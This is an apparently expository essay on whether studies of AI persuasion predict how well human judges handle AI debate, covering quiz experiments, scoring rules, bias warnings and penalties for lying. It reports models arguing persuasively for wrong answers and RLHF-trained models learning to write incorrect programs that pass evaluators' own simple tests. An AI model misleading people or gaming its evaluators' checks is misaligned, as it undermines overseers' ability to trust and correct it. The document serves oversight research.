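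A follow-up study used another model, DeepSeek v3, and replaced the forecasting questions with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. The table shows how often quiz takers answered correctly.

| Partner | Quiz taken alone | Partner argued for the right answer | Partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
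| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) |

Paying these people for accuracy was not enough to keep them from being misled. Everyone could earn the reward, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been even easier to mislead without it. But people who accepted a wrong answer gave up money by doing so, which makes it less likely that participants in the persuasion studies move a slider just to be polite to the AI.

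In percentage points, both models did more harm than good, partly because somebody who is right 70% of the time can gain only 30 points but can lose 70, a limit Liu and colleagues mention. Measuring the effects in log-odds, as in the toy model, accounts for this. Claude's pull is about 0.69 toward the truth and 0.65 away from it, while DeepSeek's is 0.51 toward the truth and 0.80 away. If the two pulls added together, a debate between two copies of Claude would leave quiz takers at 71%, about where they started, and a debate between two copies of DeepSeek would leave them at 70%, more than five points worse off than on their own. Nobody has run those debates, and these estimates assume no rebuttal gain.

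Claude was more persuasive than the human partners, whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. On the question types that the two studies shared, DeepSeek was more persuasive than the humans only when it argued for the wrong answer. People chose the wrong answer 35% of the time when DeepSeek argued for it and 28% of the time when a human did. This comparison is rough because it is between participants in different studies.

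The researchers also looked for features of the chats that might explain the models' success. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the humans 14, but length no longer predicted persuasion once the analysis included other features of style. Words that express total conviction, such as "absolutely" and "completely", still did. Liars can easily sound confident, so relying on a confident tone doesn't protect a judge from them.

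### Learning from repeated contact

The models became less persuasive as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders didn't. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 points more often than they followed a human, and this lead shrank by about a point per question. DeepSeek's lead started at 7 points and shrank by 0.8 points per question.

Most of the decline came when the models argued for wrong answers. In those cases, Claude's success rate fell by 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points between the first question and the tenth. When Claude argued for right answers, its success rate fell by 0.5 points per question, or about 4 points in total, a decline too small to distinguish from zero. If both trends are real, average accuracy rose by about 5 points over the quiz because people's sensitivity improved, meaning they got better at telling good advice from bad.

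Another result looks more like scepticism. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while the model argued for the wrong one. Afterwards they followed Claude's advice 60% of the time, down from 73%, and DeepSeek's 57% of the time, down from 67%. These figures include both good and bad advice. There was no similar drop with human partners, as there should have been if the cause were simply that better-informed people are more likely to catch a falsehood and less likely to need help later. All of these analyses were exploratory.

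A debate judge could learn in the same way if she heard the same models often enough. However, people seem to have learned mainly from questions they already felt sure about, and debate is for questions the judge can't be sure about. Part of what people learned is also that the model will argue for false answers, which a debate judge knows from the start.

Recchia and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of money itself. They told half of the 192 participants in their first study about a possible £6 bonus, and this made no detectable difference to accuracy. But the bonus went only to participants whose way of questioning the AI, when a model imitated it, raised that model's accuracy by ten points, and nobody earned it. In their second study, people who joined in a later wave could earn $15 for each correct answer on top of a flat fee. The comparison group in that wave was right 74%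 of the time, the same as in the wave without the bonus. The researchers had also changed the instructions, so this isn't a clean test either, but $15 per correct answer is far more than most experiments pay.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward can also affect how honestly a judge reports her confidence. A scoring rule is a formula that calculates a score from the judge's stated probability and the outcome. The rule is proper if she does best, on average, by stating the probability she believes.

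In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) deliberately used a payment scheme that was not a proper scoring rule. Evaluators judged whether computer programs were correct. They earned $9 for a right verdict at full confidence and $4 for one at 75% confidence. They earned $1 for a wrong verdict at full confidence, $2 for one at 75%, and $2 for answering "unsure".

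The table compares this scheme with two proper scoring rules, for a judge who is actually 75% sure. The log score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability she assigned to the correct answer. Michael and colleagues used this score in their debates, but with a penalty for extra rounds. The squared error is the Brier score, for which lower is better.

| Stated confidence | Average log score | Average squared error | Average pay under Wen and colleagues' scheme |
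|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | 0.25 | $2.00 |
| 75% | −0.81 | 0.19 | $3.50 |
| 100% | minus infinity | 0.25 | $7.00 |

Both proper rules favour the honest report of 75%. Under the payment scheme, the judge does best by claiming certainty, even if she has no idea. Tossing a coin and declaring full confidence earns her $5 on average, while admitting she is unsure earns $2. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from staying undecided, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidences as real probabilities.

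The log rule works because of how the average score depends on the report. If the judge believes an answer has probability p and states q, her expected score is

p log₂(q) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − q).

This is highest where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is true only when q = p.

A proper scoring rule removes the judge's temptation to exaggerate, but it doesn't make her belief correct. If a skilled liar has made her 90% sure of a falsehood, she'll honestly report 90%. The rule does give her a reason to keep asking questions. In the debates of Michael and colleagues, a judge who moved from 50% to certainty in the right answer gained one point, the same amount she would lose for twenty extra rounds. This incentive helps only if she can learn something useful from more rounds.

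### Warnings about the speaker

A debate judge knows that one advocate is defending a false answer. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tests how a warning affects people who hear only one advocate. The preregistered experiment ran in December 2025 and January 2026 with 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT then tried to change their mind over three rounds, and was instructed not to make anything up.

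Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message, and another quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The last group read the same message as the third, plus facts about the political ties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him beside a leading politician from that party.

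Without a message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the message about the opposing party and by 0.86 after the version with Altman. The Altman version therefore reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). It also reduced the share of people who completely gave up the belief from 34% to 22%. The general warning made no detectable difference.

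The strongest message left people wrong more often, judged by the economists' consensus. ChatGPT was arguing for that consensus, so the people who resisted it were resisting good arguments. No group heard ChatGPT argue for a false claim, so the experiment can't show whether the message made people better at telling true claims from false ones or only more sceptical.

In the transcripts, people who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued back more, and they were no more dismissive, according to an AI model that compared the conversations. This could reflect sensitivity, but people can also argue hard without weighing the evidence well. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the message prompted people to defend their side against a political opponent.

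The toy model shows why the difference matters for debate. Suppose a warning weakens every argument by 28%, the prior is even and there is no rebuttal gain. If the true case has a pull of 2 and the false case a pull of 1, the warning lowers the judge's accuracy from 73% to 67%. If the false case is stronger, with a pull of 1.5 against 1, the warning raises her accuracy from 38% to 41%. Scepticism moves her closer to her prior, which helps when the advocates are misleading her on balance and harms when they are informing her.

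A warning to a debate judge doesn't identify which advocate to distrust, so it resembles the general message more than the political ones, although the general message was much vaguer. Mock jurors who knew that two experts disagreed mostly became more sceptical of both. *Expert Evidence*, a review of that research, reports that jurors who enjoy thinking hard about problems seem better at noticing when a study lacks a control group. Choosing judges for that ability may improve accuracy more than telling them to be careful.

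### Time to read and means to check

A lack of time is easy to confuse with a lack of evidence, because a judge in a hurry can't use the evidence she has. Wen and colleagues studied people who had evidence but little time. They trained two small language models of the period for human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training hardly made the models' answers more accurate, but it made their mistakes harder for people to spot.

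| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, imitating people's verdicts on similar arguments | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Story questions, imitating people's general preferences between chatbots | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programming problems, passing two simple tests | 31% → 46% | up 18 points |

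On the story questions, evaluators had the full text and three minutes. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (words and word fragments), which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read. Evaluators chose between two answers, so an error rate of 59% is worse than guessing. Other people had earlier settled the right answers by reading the stories without a time limit, so the questions were within human ability. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limit, so we can't tell how many of the errors came from haste.

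On the programming problems, evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code. In a pilot study, they had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, as a stand-in for human approval. The trained model learned to write incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, and its code was harder to read. Running the code gave evaluators a real way to check it, but training had taught the model to pass the kind of simple tests they used.

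Judges in the human debates about hidden stories worked under nearly the reverse conditions. They could not read the story but could take as long as they liked, and they chose the right answer 84% of the time. The comparison is loose because different people argued and judged in the two experiments, but it suggests how debate can save time. The debaters find the relevant quotations, and a judge can read a verified one in seconds. Quoted passages also helped the hurried readers in the first study by Parrish and colleagues.

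### Twenty minutes of research

In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants had more time and access to the web but did no better than if they had always agreed with GPT-4. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants gave a first guess, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants' final answers were right on 73% to 74%.

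Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and rose again after their research, even on questions it got wrong. Their written comments help explain this. Many looked for something that contradicted the model, found nothing, and took that as support. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

An empty search can be weak evidence for an answer. Suppose a search would turn up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, which takes somebody from 75% to 80%. But the searches that do find a contradiction should lower confidence sharply. For wrong answers as a group, the average change in log-odds would be

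0.7 × ln(0.95/0.70) + 0.3 × ln(0.05/0.30) ≈ −0.32.

Someone who weighs the evidence correctly should therefore become less confident, on average, in wrong answers. Participants became more confident in them, which suggests that they read too much into finding nothing. Their confidence grew less when the model was wrong than when it was right, so they were at least somewhat sensitive to the difference.

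Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't improve their accuracy. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of its questions were likely to help a layperson find the mistake. An opponent in a debate has a stronger incentive to point out a mistake, if it can find one.

In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it, which is closer to having an opponent. They moved less toward the answer the model preferred and were more accurate when it was wrong. But there was no overall benefit, and the probabilities they gave were further from the truth on average. The model was usually right, so moving less toward its answer usually meant moving less toward the correct one.

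### Deferring to the model

Some earlier results had made unaided judges look more capable. Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people chatting with a model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. They suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found a different pattern on the factual questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none. Many may have answered when they knew the answer and gone along with the model when they didn't. Harder questions would also lead to longer chats and more mistakes, but that is consistent with this explanation.

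A judge can score well with this strategy without any skill at judging arguments. A judge who knows the answer to 30% of the questions and guesses the rest scores 65% on her own. If she instead defers to a model that is right 75% of the time whenever she doesn't know, she scores 82.5%, which is better than either of them alone. But she catches the model's errors only on questions she could have answered herself. As the questions get harder, she knows fewer of the answers, until she approves whatever the model says.

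Judges' prior knowledge causes the same difficulty in the COVID-19 and science debates, but hardly any in debates about hidden stories.

### When lying costs the advocate something

Changing the advocates' incentives may help more than changing the judge's. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested this with mathematics problems from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. For each problem, they picked two participants at random to be experts and showed them the right answer. The experts then told the other participants to choose "a" or "b". One expert earned money when these listeners answered correctly, and the other had the opposite incentive. The listeners didn't know which expert was which. They had 60 seconds per problem and won 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and neither won nor lost money if they left it blank.

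Listeners made better decisions than people who heard no experts, although in theory they should have ignored such statements as cheap talk. Experts sometimes told the truth even when they had a reason to lie, and the gain came from problems on which both experts were truthful. Listeners seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed were right. Debaters with assigned sides never agree, so this part of the benefit would disappear in a debate.

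Listeners improved further when the experts faced a penalty for lying or a chance that the experimenter would expose a false statement. Both measures often made the experts more honest. Small penalties could work as well as large ones, and adding a small penalty made the threat of exposure much more effective.

In another version the experts faced no penalties, always disagreed, and could exchange reasons with each other. This didn't make them more truthful, but listeners still did better than when they heard only the experts' bare statements. This version is the most like a debate, and its result goes against the idea that two contradictory advocates merely cancel each other out. The experiment introduced reasons and replies at the same time, so we can't tell which helped. The subject probably mattered too, since a listener can often check a step in a school mathematics problem within a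 minute.

*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) uses the same experiments to examine who benefits. When the experts gave only bare statements, people with low SAT mathematics scores did worse than people with high scores. Penalties for lying, a chance that lies would be exposed, and an exchange of reasons between the experts each helped the low scorers enough to close this gap. Only some of the penalties and checks closed the gap between easy and difficult problems, and when the experts exchanged reasons, people still did significantly worse on the difficult ones. This is a mixed result for supervising AI, because developers need help mainly with problems that are hard for everyone.

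Penalties are also harder to apply to AI debaters. Boudreau and McCubbins could punish every lie because they had the answer key, but a developer with an answer key wouldn't need a debate. A developer can still check some individual claims, such as whether a quotation is genuine or a program crashes, and penalise false ones. The finding about small penalties suggests that occasional checks might be enough. But it may not apply to models, because a model trained only to win might lack the reluctance that people often feel about lying for 50 cents.

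### Which differences weaken the inference

The persuasion studies can't be dismissed just because nobody paid the participants to be right. The quiz experiments came close to removing that difference in incentives, and a single model still misled large numbers of people. The objection that a judge might have more time isn't strong either, at least for specialist questions that a layperson can't settle by searching.

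Warnings weaken the inference only about the size of the effect. A wary judge will probably move less than a typical participant in a persuasion study, so a 12-point shift in a survey may overstate the same speech's effect on her. Nothing in the warning experiment suggests that a warning would make her better at telling which side is right.

The strongest reasons to expect a different result from debate are a way to check particular claims and a penalty for advocates who make false ones. Most persuasion studies have neither, and a debate doesn't automatically have them either.
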